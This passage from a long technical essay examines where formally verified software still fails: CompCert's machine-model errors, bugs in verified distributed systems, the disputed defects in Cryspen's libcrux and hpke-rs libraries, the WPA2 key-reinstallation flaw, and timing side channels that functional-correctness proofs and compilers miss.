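| Expansion of memory copying, on four processors | Wrong test for whether two registers are the same | Wrong code without any warning |
| Model of PowerPC | Wrong meaning of register 0 in some loads and stores | None, but the proof used a wrong specification |
| Model of x86 | Wrong rule for setting a flag after comparing floating-point numbers | None, but the proof used a wrong specification |

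Newer releases have corrected similar errors. AbsInt's *CompCert v3.11*, from June 2022, fixed how the RISC-V model treats "not a number" values when converting between two floating-point formats. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, from February 2026, fixed errors in how the front end handles switch statements and in address formats for 64-bit Arm.

A model can also be wrong without having caused a bug yet. Some abstract instructions expand into sequences that overwrite a spare register, and the specification has to list every such register so that the verified code keeps nothing important there. The lists were incomplete for three kinds of processor. In some cases they omitted the register that holds the return address, where the processor continues when a function ends. Apparently this never produced wrong code, because CompCert did not keep lasting data in the missing registers. But many compilers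 speed up functions that call no others by not saving the return address. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that if somebody had added this optimisation for 64-bit Arm or RISC-V, all the proofs would still have succeeded, but some compiled functions would have been wrong.

They found a similar problem in CompCert-KVX, a version they helped develop for another processor. That processor has a load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. The model also returned 0 for invalid addresses, but CompCert considers an address invalid if it lies outside the program's own block of memory, while the processor treats it as invalid only if it lies outside the whole page. Just past the end of a block, the model therefore gave 0 where the real processor might return anything. The developers changed the model so that the result is undefined.

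None of the defects that Monniaux and Boulmé found were in CompCert's verified parts. None came from Coq either, although it has had about one critical bug a year, or from the translation to OCaml, or from the axioms (statements assumed without proof) that let verified code call unverified OCaml code. Academic researchers put much effort into eliminating the translation and these axioms. Monniaux and Boulmé suspect that this effort is partly misplaced, and would rather someone checked the machine models against real processors. They assume, reasonably enough for CompCert, that nobody on the project was trying to exploit a bug in Coq.

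### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages. Often each computer keeps a copy of the same data, so that the service survives if one fails. The *protocol* is the set of rules that keeps the copies consistent even if messages get lost, arrive twice or arrive out of order. Protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly, so they are a natural target for verification.

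Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). IronFleet uses the Multi-Paxos protocol, and Verdi uses Raft, to make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar stores data under a weaker guarantee called *causal consistency*. For example, if Alice posts a question and Bob answers it, anyone who has read the answer should also be able to find the question.

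Verified code sends messages and writes to disk through a layer of *interface code*, also called a *shim*, that connects it to the operating system. Developers usually write the shim by hand and leave it unverified. The proof depends on assumptions about the shim, for instance that it delivers each message whole.

The researchers read the code and documentation, listed the assumptions they could find, and tried to break them. They wrote a tool that imitates a badly behaved but legitimate environment by reordering and duplicating packets, interrupting disk writes and returning spurious errors. If they found a bug in one system they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs known from unverified systems. They spent more than eight months searching for protocol bugs in particular. In all they found 16 bugs, which they classified as follows:

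| | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in interface code made servers crash or hang. Five concerned communication. Verdi's server relied on one call to the operating system returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when the call returned only part of it. Chapar's servers applied an update again if the network delivered it twice, so an old value could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's verified algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the shim used UDP, a protocol that may lose or repeat packets.

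Three bugs concerned the disk. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it removed the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. The remaining three concerned limits on resources. One of these is hard to classify because it occurred in a function that Coq had generated from verified code. The leading server called this function to collect missing entries when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function called itself once for each entry, ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof was correct, but stack memory has no limit in the model, much like the whole numbers in the factorial program.

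The bugs in the verification tools were outside the part that reasons about proofs, but they could have made a proof worthless. IronFleet's developers ran the verifier through a build program called NuBuild, which searched the verifier's output for the number of errors. If the underlying prover crashed, the output still reported zero errors and mentioned the crash further down. NuBuild stopped reading after the first message, so it then accepted every program, including one that asserted something false. This could happen in practice, because the IronFleet package contained a prover that could not start, as its 64-bit program came with 32-bit libraries. Another bug made the verifier report that the files had passed if the user interrupted it.

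One of the two specification bugs was in an example program for Chapar. A user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and a check should confirm that anyone who can read the post can also get the photo. The check mistakenly tested whether the post was empty, but the program had just established that the post said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail. An accepted proof that establishes little or nothing about the intended property is called a *vacuous proof*.

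### The patch that removed duplicate detection

The other specification bug concerned IronFleet. Suppose the servers maintain a counter and a client sends the request "add 1". If no reply comes, the client cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so it sends the request again. If the servers receive and execute both copies, the counter goes up by 2. To prevent this, clients number their requests, and IronFleet's servers recognise numbers they have already handled.

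Fonseca and colleagues disabled this mechanism by changing seven lines of the implementation, and the patched server still passed verification. The specification required the servers to behave like a single machine working through a list of requests, but it did not require each request to appear in the list only once. The researchers confirmed this with a second, machine-checked proof, which combined IronFleet's specification with that of a counter and showed that the counter could have any value after a single "add 1".

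IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They already knew that the specification did not cover duplicates, their definition of consistency did not include them, and the application could filter them out. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Their position is defensible, since the server they released did remove duplicates. But the researchers, who study such systems professionally, did not notice the omission at first. A user who read only that IronFleet was verified would probably expect a request to "add 1" to take effect only once, and the verifier would not warn a programmer who later broke the duplicate removal by accident. By the definition given earlier, this is a weak specification. Such cases are not rare. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems.

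### Protocol bugs in systems without proofs

Both studies can be read as encouraging or discouraging. On the encouraging reading, whole classes of error disappeared wherever there was a proof. Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of confirmed bug reports for four widely used unverified distributed systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra) and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, because a verified component can fail only if a mistake in the code coincides with a mistake in the specification or the tools that lets exactly that error through. The seven-line patch is an example of such a coincidence, but someone constructed it deliberately.

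Only 12 of the 555 bugs in the same sample, about 2 percent, were protocol bugs. Storage on individual machines accounted for 230 and management tools for 160, and the verified prototypes had little of either. The comparison is rough, because the four systems have many complex features and many users, and came under a different kind of scrutiny. Protocol bugs may also do damage out of proportion to their number. Still, verifying only the protocol would not address most of the reported kinds of bug.

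The absence of bugs in the verified parts is also partly a matter of definition. If verified code misbehaves despite a valid proof, the bug is attributed to an assumption or a model. For example, a crash in a verified Verdi function was classified as an interface code bug. The Csmith experiment avoids this problem because it compared only the final output of each compiler, so it could have exposed an error in CompCert's optimiser however the error was classified. Of the three studies, it therefore seems to me the best evidence that verification prevents bugs in practice.

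The remaining bugs were concentrated in small parts of the code at the boundary of what had been verified. In the three distributed systems, these parts came to a few hundred lines each, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base, and Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for them that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers can also verify more of the system. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no bugs in its interface code, though one system is weak evidence. Since 2011, CompCert's developers have added a verified parser, a verified type-checker and verified handling of bit fields. They cannot do the same for the preprocessor, because it has no mathematical specification to verify it against.

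## How did defects get into verified cryptography?

Cryptography is easier to specify than the C preprocessor because its standards already define each algorithm as an exact calculation. Verified cryptographic routines now run in Firefox and Linux, but they have had defects too. In 2026, a researcher's findings about two libraries led to a public dispute over what "formally verified" should mean.

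### Correct code and secure protocols

People prove two things about cryptography. An *implementation proof* shows that code computes the function defined in the standard. This is functional correctness, as in seL4. A *protocol security proof* shows that an attacker in a mathematical model cannot do certain things, such as learn a key or impersonate someone.

A very simple cipher shows why neither implies the other. Two people share a key k, a string of random bits as long as the message m, and the sender transmits

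```
c = m XOR k
```

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The receiver computes c XOR k to recover m. If k is random and never reused, every string c is equally likely whatever m is, so an eavesdropper learns only the message's length. This proves that the cipher is secure, but doesn't cover the programs that implement it. The proof would still be valid if a faulty program encrypted only every second bit and sent half the message in the clear.

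Now suppose somebody has proved that a program computes m XOR k correctly, and a user encrypts two messages with the same key. The eavesdropper can combine the results:

```
c1 XOR c2 = (m1 XOR k) XOR (m2 XOR k) = m1 XOR m2
```

The key cancels out, often leaving enough information to reconstruct both messages. The implementation proof is still valid, because the program computed what its specification required.

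Many practical ciphers generate a long stream of bits from a short key and a *nonce*, a number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. If a nonce repeats, so does the stream, and the two copies cancel in the same way.

Protocol proofs use one of two kinds of model. In a *symbolic* model, messages are expressions and the attacker can only perform listed operations, such as decrypting a message when it has the key. In a *computational* model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker can be any program with limited running time. A proof in this second kind of model shows that a successful attacker could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard.

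Joining the two kinds of proof requires showing that the code carries out the protocol that the security proof describes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI-written proofs to do this for key parts of the Signal messenger's code. They call these the first proofs to connect protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. According to a report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they covered, but the same method detected known flaws in older versions.

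### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, the long-standing security standard for Wi-Fi, had a published security proof and turned out to have a serious flaw anyway. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point already share a long-term key, usually derived from the password. They then exchange four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The phone sends a random number of its own, and both sides can now compute a fresh session key.
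3. The access point confirms that it has the session key.
4. The phone acknowledges this.

The phone then *installs* the session key, meaning it starts using the key to encrypt data. It also sets its packet counter to the starting value. The counter supplies the nonces, so it must never go back while the key stays the same.

If the fourth message does not arrive, the access point resends the third in case the phone missed it. Many devices then reinstalled the same session key, which reset the counter. The next packets therefore reused nonces, and anyone recording the traffic could combine packets as in the example above. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, 2017) described this flaw and showed that an attacker could trigger it deliberately.

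Changhua He and colleagues had proved in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005) that the handshake keeps the session key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. Both results still hold, since the attacker never learns the key. But their model ended once the two sides had agreed on a key, so it did not cover when a device installs it. Proofs about the encryption assume that no nonce repeats. Each proof was correct, but nobody had proved that the handshake guaranteed this.

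The repair was a small change that forbids a device from installing a key it is already using. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger proved the patched protocol secure in a model that includes key installation and the counters (*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*).

An implementation proof would not have helped here. Code that faithfully followed the standard had the flaw, so a verifier would have approved it.

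### Nine defects in unverified code

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in the language Rust. It combines routines from an older verified library, HACL*, with new code for algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Cryspen also developed hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to the holder of a public key and which Signal uses. (In June 2026 it moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off, as it reported in *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), so some critics now write "CE Labs" where they used to write "Cryspen".)

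*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines both libraries and describes thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. It focuses on the *verification boundary*, the line between code that machine-checked proofs cover and code that users trust without such proofs. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code, and four were in formal specifications and proofs.

The unverified defect that is easiest to follow concerns a single processor instruction. SHA-3, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled string, repeatedly XORs two strings and then rotates the result, moving bits that drop off one end to the other. With eight bits and a rotation by one place, it looks like this:

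```
10010110 XOR 00000111 = 10010001
rotate right by 1     = 11001000
```

Newer Arm processors do both steps in one instruction. For processors without that instruction, libcrux had a *fallback* made of ordinary instructions. The fallback had not been proved correct, and it passed the wrong arguments, so SHA-3 gave wrong results. Two other algorithms use SHA-3 to generate random-looking numbers: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both therefore failed too, according to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025).

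Filippo Valsorda reported the problem in November 2025, after the same seed gave him different public keys and signatures on an Apple computer and on an Arm server running Linux. An affected machine could probably still verify its own signatures because it made the same mistake every time, which may be why the bug was not obvious. Running the official test examples on an affected machine would have revealed it, but the developers tested on newer Arm machines, which never used the fallback.

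Other defects were ordinary programming errors near the verified routines. In hpke-rs, nonces came from a 32-bit counter that silently returned to zero after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages. The nonces then repeated, as in the Wi-Fi flaw, but for a different reason. The code checked for overflow, but against a number that a 32-bit counter cannot reach. According to RustSec, the vulnerability database for Rust, the bug affects only applications that encrypt 2³² messages in one session. At a thousand messages a second, that takes about 50 days.

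A check in the ML-DSA verifier was equally useless. Every signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject the signature if any of them is too large. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company, gives the figures for the smallest version of ML-DSA. All the numbers must be below 130,994, but libcrux compared them with 262,066 because somebody had doubled one constant. The signature format cannot represent a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature. Honest signers were unaffected because the signing code used the right limit, but a dishonest signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected.

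That check was in the code that decides whether a signature is valid. The developers had marked only 27 modules for verification, mainly low-level arithmetic and encoding, and these did not include the top-level code for signing, checking signatures and generating keys. Most users would expect signature checking to be the main thing a verified signature library verifies.

Bertie, another of Cryspen's projects, has the same problem at the protocol level. It implements TLS 1.3, which protects web connections, and researchers have studied its handshake with formal methods. Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) points out that its client never checks whether a server's certificate is for the right website or comes from a recognised authority, so an impostor can use a certificate it made itself. A handshake proof can establish that the client shares a secret with whoever holds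 a particular key, but the client still has to check the certificate to know whose key it is.

### A wrong constant in the ML-KEM specification

Other errors were in the specifications, while the programs were correct. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three such errors in ML-KEM.

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328. To keep messages short, the sender compresses each number to d bits, and the receiver scales it back up:

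```
Decompress(y) = 3329 * y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number
```

Integer division on a computer drops the remainder, so to round to the nearest integer, one adds half the divisor before dividing. Here the divisor is 2^d, so the specification should have added 2^(d−1), but it added 1664 for every d. That constant is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329 and half of it, rounded down, is 1664. The author apparently used the same constant for both functions.

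| d | y | Result in the standard | Result in Cryspen's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The first two rows matter most. ML-KEM represents each secret bit as 0 or 1665 and hides it by adding small random errors. The receiver reads any number from 833 to 2496 as a 1 and any other number as a 0, which leaves room for errors of several hundred in either direction. The specification instead represents the two bits as 832 and 2496. Both are at the edge of their range, and an error of +1 is enough to turn either bit into the other, so a program that met this specification would not work.

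Symbolic Software's claim that the specification and the standard disagree on every input is slightly too strong. It is correct for every value of d in the standard except 11, which the largest version of ML-KEM uses. For d = 11, the two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

The second error is in encryption. ML-KEM converts lists of numbers into a different form to multiply them quickly, and must convert the product back before adding anything in the original form. The specification left out the conversion back when computing one half of the ciphertext, so it added numbers in two different forms, like adding inches to centimetres. It correctly included the conversion when computing the other half and in decryption.

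Both mistakes were in the first version of the file, from August 2024. The Rust code was correct throughout, so trying to prove that it matched the specification would have exposed the mistakes. Nobody completed that proof. The developers' build settings *admitted* the relevant module, meaning that the proof checker accepted its claims without checking them, but a table in the documentation listed the module as fully verified.

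The third error was a false lemma (a step in a larger proof) that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, all fit in a single bit. A proof checker should reject this at once, but the build skipped the module by default because it was on a list of slow modules. Symbolic Software found no script or automatic test that switched the check on. The documentation listed this module, too, as fully verified.

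The fourth error is in ML-DSA. A function in the specification should multiply x by y, but its definition multiplies x by x. The developers had hidden this definition from the automatic solver to save work, so the proofs instead use axioms that correctly describe the intended behaviour. I think Symbolic Software overstates the damage when it concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code as correct. If somebody corrected the definition, the axioms would be true and every proof that relied only on them would remain valid. However, a later proof that used both the faulty definition and the axioms could prove anything, because the two contradict each other.

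None of the four cases involved a checker examining a complete proof and approving a program that gave wrong answers. They are better evidence of how the project was run than of the limits of proof. The documentation contained claims that nobody had established, and users could not easily tell.

### Cryspen's reply and the record of HACL*

On February 12, 2026, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that a library can use formal verification and still have bugs, and that developers need to state its guarantees precisely (Bhargavan, 2026). A proof covers particular modules and properties. Within those limits it removes whole classes of bugs, so reviewers and testers can concentrate on whatever it doesn't cover. This remainder needs the same review and testing as any other code, and Bhargavan says bugs have turned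 up there in many projects over the past decade.

Verification removes common kinds of bugs. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing and Specter (2021) studied vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries and found that 37.2 percent were memory errors, while only 27.2 percent were in the cryptography itself. Proofs like those Bhargavan's teams write rule out memory errors in the code they cover, and many mathematical errors too.

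His best evidence is HACL*, which researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University built. HACL* had four basic algorithms when *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F** (2017) described it, and it now covers most modern ones. A tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified code in the language F*. About 1,800 further lines of C are unverified "stubs" that connect the generated code to different kinds of machine.

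Bhargavan says that in nine years of use the developers twice found bugs in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the stubs, for instance in code that handles byte order. The stubs are only 1.3 percent of the C and assembly code, so the proofs evidently made a large difference. This comparison slightly exaggerates their effect, since platform-specific code is error-prone anyway and the developers could not test it on every machine. The proofs also did not make the code much slower. *The Last Mile* (2019) reports that HACL*'s C code can be as fast as the fastest unverified C, though only with an unverified compiler.

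The two specification bugs in HACL* deserve more attention than they have had in this dispute. Bhargavan writes that the team had to change "the code and proofs" after finding them, so the code had also been wrong, and valid proofs had shown that it matched a wrong specification. By contrast, the mistakes in libcrux's ML-KEM specification never reached the program, because nobody had finished the proofs. Two specification bugs that reached the code in nine years is still a very good record for a library the size of HACL*.

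Bhargavan is more modest about libcrux. The library is young, with version numbers below 0.1, and its proofs cover many core modules but not all. In the *libcrux* documentation, Cryspen asks anyone who wants to use it in a product to contact the maintainers first. Bhargavan writes that the SHA-3 fallback was his own mistake and that another recent bug was in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. He adds that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

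Coverage is also partial because proofs take a long time. In the talk *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan estimated that each verified component of TLS takes many student-years, with 90 percent of the time going into memory safety for C and assembly. Writing the code in Rust avoids much of that work because Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors. If developers had to finish every proof before releasing anything, users would have to wait years or use a library with no proofs.

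Bhargavan's essay defends verification in general well, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the documentation. It also doesn't address the ML-KEM errors, which Symbolic Software published later the same day. He writes that developers must reverify all the code before merging any change, but Symbolic Software found that the build skipped slow modules by default. Both may be true if "reverify" means running the build with its usual settings, though a successful run would then establish less than most readers would assume.

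### What remains in dispute

Neither side disputes that the fallback was wrong or that bugs cluster in unverified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, accepts that verification is valuable, that it catches errors that testing misses, and that the specification errors did not affect the running programs. It also says that the first five defects it reported were not the kind that formal verification is designed to catch. Cryspen has admitted its mistake in the fallback, started to revise its documentation, and announced in its *Security Policy* that from February 2026 it would publish an advisory for every release that fixes a bug. Its earlier marketing, quoted in Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), promised "the highest level of assurance". Its current product description, *libcrux library*, claims to eliminate certain bugs from "large sections"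 of the code.

Whether there were bugs "in the verified code" depends on what the phrase covers. Bhargavan seems to mean program modules with completed proofs. Kobeissi includes specifications and proof files, and relies on what the documentation listed as verified. I find Kobeissi's usage more helpful to someone choosing a library, because the documentation is all they normally see. Bhargavan's is better for judging whether proofs work.

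They also disagree about how the bugs were disclosed. Symbolic Software says it submitted four tested fixes, and that Cryspen closed them, blocked its account, called the disclosures irresponsible and then used the fixes without credit. Cryspen's policy was to close reports that did not go through its private channel. The record on credit is mixed. Cryspen's advisory for hpke-rs, reproduced by OSV (2026), names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the issues, and the ML-DSA fixes in March also credited him.

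Both sides have commercial interests. Cryspen and CE Labs make their living from verified software and the tools for producing it. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs, with benchmarks showing that it was usually faster. These interests don't make the technical findings less reliable, since anyone can check a wrong constant, but they are a reason for caution about how strongly each side describes the findings. For example, Symbolic Software wrote that a missing check in hpke-rs left forward secrecy "completely broken", but GCVE's *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret* (2026) notes that applications using hpke-rs together with libcrux were not affected.

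Severity ratings differ just as much. Cryspen's advisory rates the hpke-rs problems as moderate, while OSV's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) gives the repeating nonce 9.3 out of 10. For a set of libcrux fixes from February, GCVE (2026) reproduces a low rating, but VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* gives 8.7. The 8.7 is entirely for making a program crash, not for exposing secrets.

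The following advisories for Cryspen's libraries have appeared since December 2025, and those from May and July 2026 concern further defects:

| Advisory | Library part | Defect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | SHA-3 on some Arm processors | Fallback gave wrong results | not rated |
| February 2026 | hpke-rs | Nonces repeated after 2³² messages | moderate or critical |
| February 2026 | Key handling and a key-exchange protocol | Faulty key checks, and a crash on malformed input | low or high |
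| May 2026 | ML-DSA on Intel and AMD processors | Verifier mishandled a case in which it should reject the signature | high |
| July 2026 | AES-GCM encryption | No limit on the length of additional data | medium |
| July 2026 | AES-GCM encryption | Time taken to check a message's authentication tag could vary | medium |

The May defect, which RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) gives a severity score of 8.2, was in code written for AVX2, a set of fast instructions on Intel and AMD processors. The proofs for this code use the ML-DSA specification that contains the faulty multiplication. That error cannot have caused the bug, because the specification never becomes part of the program, but the proofs could not catch the bug because nobody had completed them.

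Other developers besides Cryspen have these problems. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, although he thinks Amazon manages them better because it runs its proofs automatically and states clearly what they cover. The Ethereum Foundation has described gaps, some previously unknown, in the formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly.

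The two newest libcrux entries in RustSec's *Advisories in category 'crypto-failure'* are from July. One reports a missing length limit, and the other reports a variation in timing. A proof of functional correctness could have caught the missing limit if the specification had included it, but it could not have caught the timing variation, because the function returns the right answer regardless of how long it takes.

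## Why do functional proofs miss side channels?

To check an authentication tag, a program compares 16 secret bytes with 16 bytes that a stranger has sent. The obvious routine stops at the first difference:

```
for i = 0 to 15:
    if secret[i] != guess[i]: return false
return true
```

A routine that compares a 16-byte secret with an input may be specified to return true exactly when all 16 bytes agree. This specification doesn't cover running time, so the routine can satisfy it and still let anyone who can measure how long it takes work out the secret.

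Suppose an attacker tries all 256 values for the first byte. The 255 wrong ones fail in the first round of the loop. The right one reaches the second round, so the answer takes slightly longer. The attacker keeps this byte, tries 256 values for the second, and so on. The last byte needs no timing, because the right guess returns true. This takes at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 256¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Real measurements are noisy, but even if the attacker has to average a thousand tries of every guess, about four million attempts are enough.

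The following routine avoids the problem by always going through 16 rounds:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    diff = diff OR (secret[i] XOR guess[i])
return diff == 0
```

Both routines return the same answer for every input, so they either both satisfy or both violate any specification that mentions only inputs and outputs. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) explains that refinement treats programs as black boxes in this way, which leaves out running time, power use and the contents of the processor's caches. Attackers have long used these effects. According to *DALC-CT* (2026), Paul Kocher published the first timing attacks on RSA and other systems in 1996.

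A routine's running time must not depend on the secret, and no one can tell from a single run whether it does. The specification could require an exact time, such as 200 processor cycles, but that would hold for only one compiler and one processor, and it would needlessly reject a routine that takes 190.

### Comparing two runs

Cryptographers try to achieve this with *constant-time* code. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, give the standard definition. A running program produces a *leakage trace*, which lists the address of every memory access and the direction of every conditional jump, but not the values it reads or writes. Some versions also list the operands of instructions whose duration varies, such as division. Let L(p, s) be the trace for public input p and secret input s.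 A program is constant-time if

```
for all p, s1, s2:   L(p, s1) = L(p, s2)
```

Despite the name, the running time may vary with public inputs, such as the length of a message. The first routine above fails the test because, for a guess that starts with 5, its trace has one round if the secret starts with 7 and at least two if the secret also starts with 5. The second routine has the same trace for every secret.

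Noninterference, the property in seL4's confidentiality theorem, is the same condition with everything an observer can see, O, in place of the leakage trace:

```
for all p, s1, s2:   O(p, s1) = O(p, s2)
```

In practice there are exceptions. A tag checker has to reveal whether the tag was right, so its specification must exempt that one bit.

No property of single runs can express this. Such a property amounts to a list of permitted runs, and a program has the property if all its runs are on the list. Take programs with one secret bit h and one visible output:

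| Program | Possible runs (h, output) | Keeps h secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Always output 0 | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | yes |
| Always output 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | yes |
| Output h | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | no |

A list that permits the first two programs must contain all four runs, so it also permits the third. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses its title term for properties of a program's whole set of runs. Another of its examples is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since whether one slow response is acceptable depends on the others.

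Proof tools can still handle such properties. One method runs two copies of the program side by side with the same public input and checks that their traces agree. Conoly and colleagues instead prove this:

```
there is a function f such that, for all p and s:   L(p, s) = f(p)
```

The proof only needs to cover one run at a time, but f must be the same for every run. If f could differ for each secret, it could return the secret itself, and the condition would not rule out any leaks.

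### The refinement paradox

Refinement preserves properties of single runs but not secrecy. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Jacob showed this in 1989.

Suppose a specification allows a program to output either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit h. Since both outputs are possible for either value of h, seeing one reveals nothing about h. A program that always outputs h refines this specification, because h is always 0 or 1. The program is therefore functionally correct even though it reveals h.

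Jaeger and Hardin extend the trick to a whole key. Each call to their program returns the last bit of the key and then moves to the next, so 256 calls reveal a 256-bit key. A leak that is harder to spot uses an operation that lists a computer's user accounts, whose order the specification does not fix. A malicious programmer sorts the accounts in ascending order if the administrator's password, read as a number, is below some threshold, and in descending order otherwise. By changing the threshold, the programmer can halve the range of possible passwords with each call, so a 40-bit password takes 40 calls. The order of equal items in the earlier sorting example could leak information in the same way. Jaeger and Hardin then tightened the specification so that the list could depend only on the accounts, but a program that waited 10 or 20 units of time, depending on the password, still satisfied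 it.

Specifications leave choices open so that programmers can pick a convenient method, and ordinary refinement allows that choice to depend on a secret. McIver and Morgan remark that this is not really a paradox, because refinement does not preserve speed either.

One remedy is to replace open choices in the specification with fixed rules. The seL4 team did this to the abstract specification before proving confidentiality, for example by fixing how the next thread to run is chosen. Murray and van Oorschot note, however, that the new scheduler might introduce timing channels, and that the theorem requires systems to switch off the normal delivery of device interrupts.

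*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) proposes a stricter refinement that also tracks the set of values a secret could still have, given what an observer has seen. If the secret h may be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the program reveals whether h is odd, the set shrinks from four values to two. A program may refine a specification only if it leaves the observer with at least as much uncertainty as the specification does. Replacing "output any value" with "output h" shrinks the set to a single value, so Morgan's rule forbids it.

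Side channels are harder to rule out on multicore processors, because one core can see another's work half done. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a routine for sending messages that adds 1 to the receiver's counter, checks whether the sender may contact the receiver, and subtracts 1 if not. The final state is correct, but the receiver may have seen the counter change and learned of the forbidden attempt. The routine also tells the sender when the receiver's queue is full, so a receiver can signal back by filling and emptying its queue. Both leaks were already known in the single-core version of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. Sun and colleagues found them in the multicore version too, and proved a corrected design secure in a model that leaves out timing.

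### Leaks that compilers add

A compiler may replace code with anything that gives the same results. Laporte (2018), in *Provably secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, shows what this can do to a function that moves a letter 13 places along the alphabet:

```
before:   return 'a' + ((x - 'a' + 13) % 26)
after:    return table[x - 'a']
```

The table holds the 26 answers. Both versions return the same letter, but the second reads from an address that depends on x. An attacker may therefore be able to tell from the cache which part of the table the program read.

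Compilers can also add jumps. Programmers often avoid a jump by writing an expression that selects one of two values. According to *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024), the compiler may translate this expression into a single instruction that takes the same time whichever value it selects, or into the jump the programmer wanted to avoid.

Two timing leaks affected Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM. In KyberSlash, which researchers disclosed in December 2023, the reference code divided a secret number by 3329. Compilers usually turn division by a fixed number into multiplication, but with some settings they produced a division instruction, whose duration depends on the secret on many processors. Researchers used the timing differences to recover keys. The source code partly caused that leak, but in the second case, from 2024, it followed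 the rules for constant-time code. It turned each secret bit into 0 or 1665 by arithmetic alone, but some versions of the compiler Clang detected that only two results were possible and produced a jump that depended on the bit. Antoon Purnal recovered a complete key in under ten minutes.

In both cases the compiled programs gave correct results, so a theorem like CompCert's would not have ruled out the leaks. In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, Barthe, Blazy and colleagues therefore asked whether a realistic compiler always turns constant-time source into constant-time machine code. They proved that a slightly modified CompCert does, reusing as much of its existing correctness proof as possible. According to Conoly and colleagues, the work covered 17 of 20 compiler passes.

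Conoly and colleagues prove the same kind of result for a compiler from a C-like language to RISC-V. The basic idea is to find a function g that computes the compiled program's trace from the source program's trace:

```
L_compiled(p, s) = g(L_source(p, s))
```

If two runs have the same source trace, they must have the same compiled trace. The table of letters fails this test. The source accesses no memory, so its trace is the same for every x, but the compiled traces contain different addresses. No function can map one source trace to several compiled traces, so the proof correctly fails. The compiler also makes choices that the source leaves open, such as where to put local variables in memory, so the proof also had to show that these choices do not depend on secrets.

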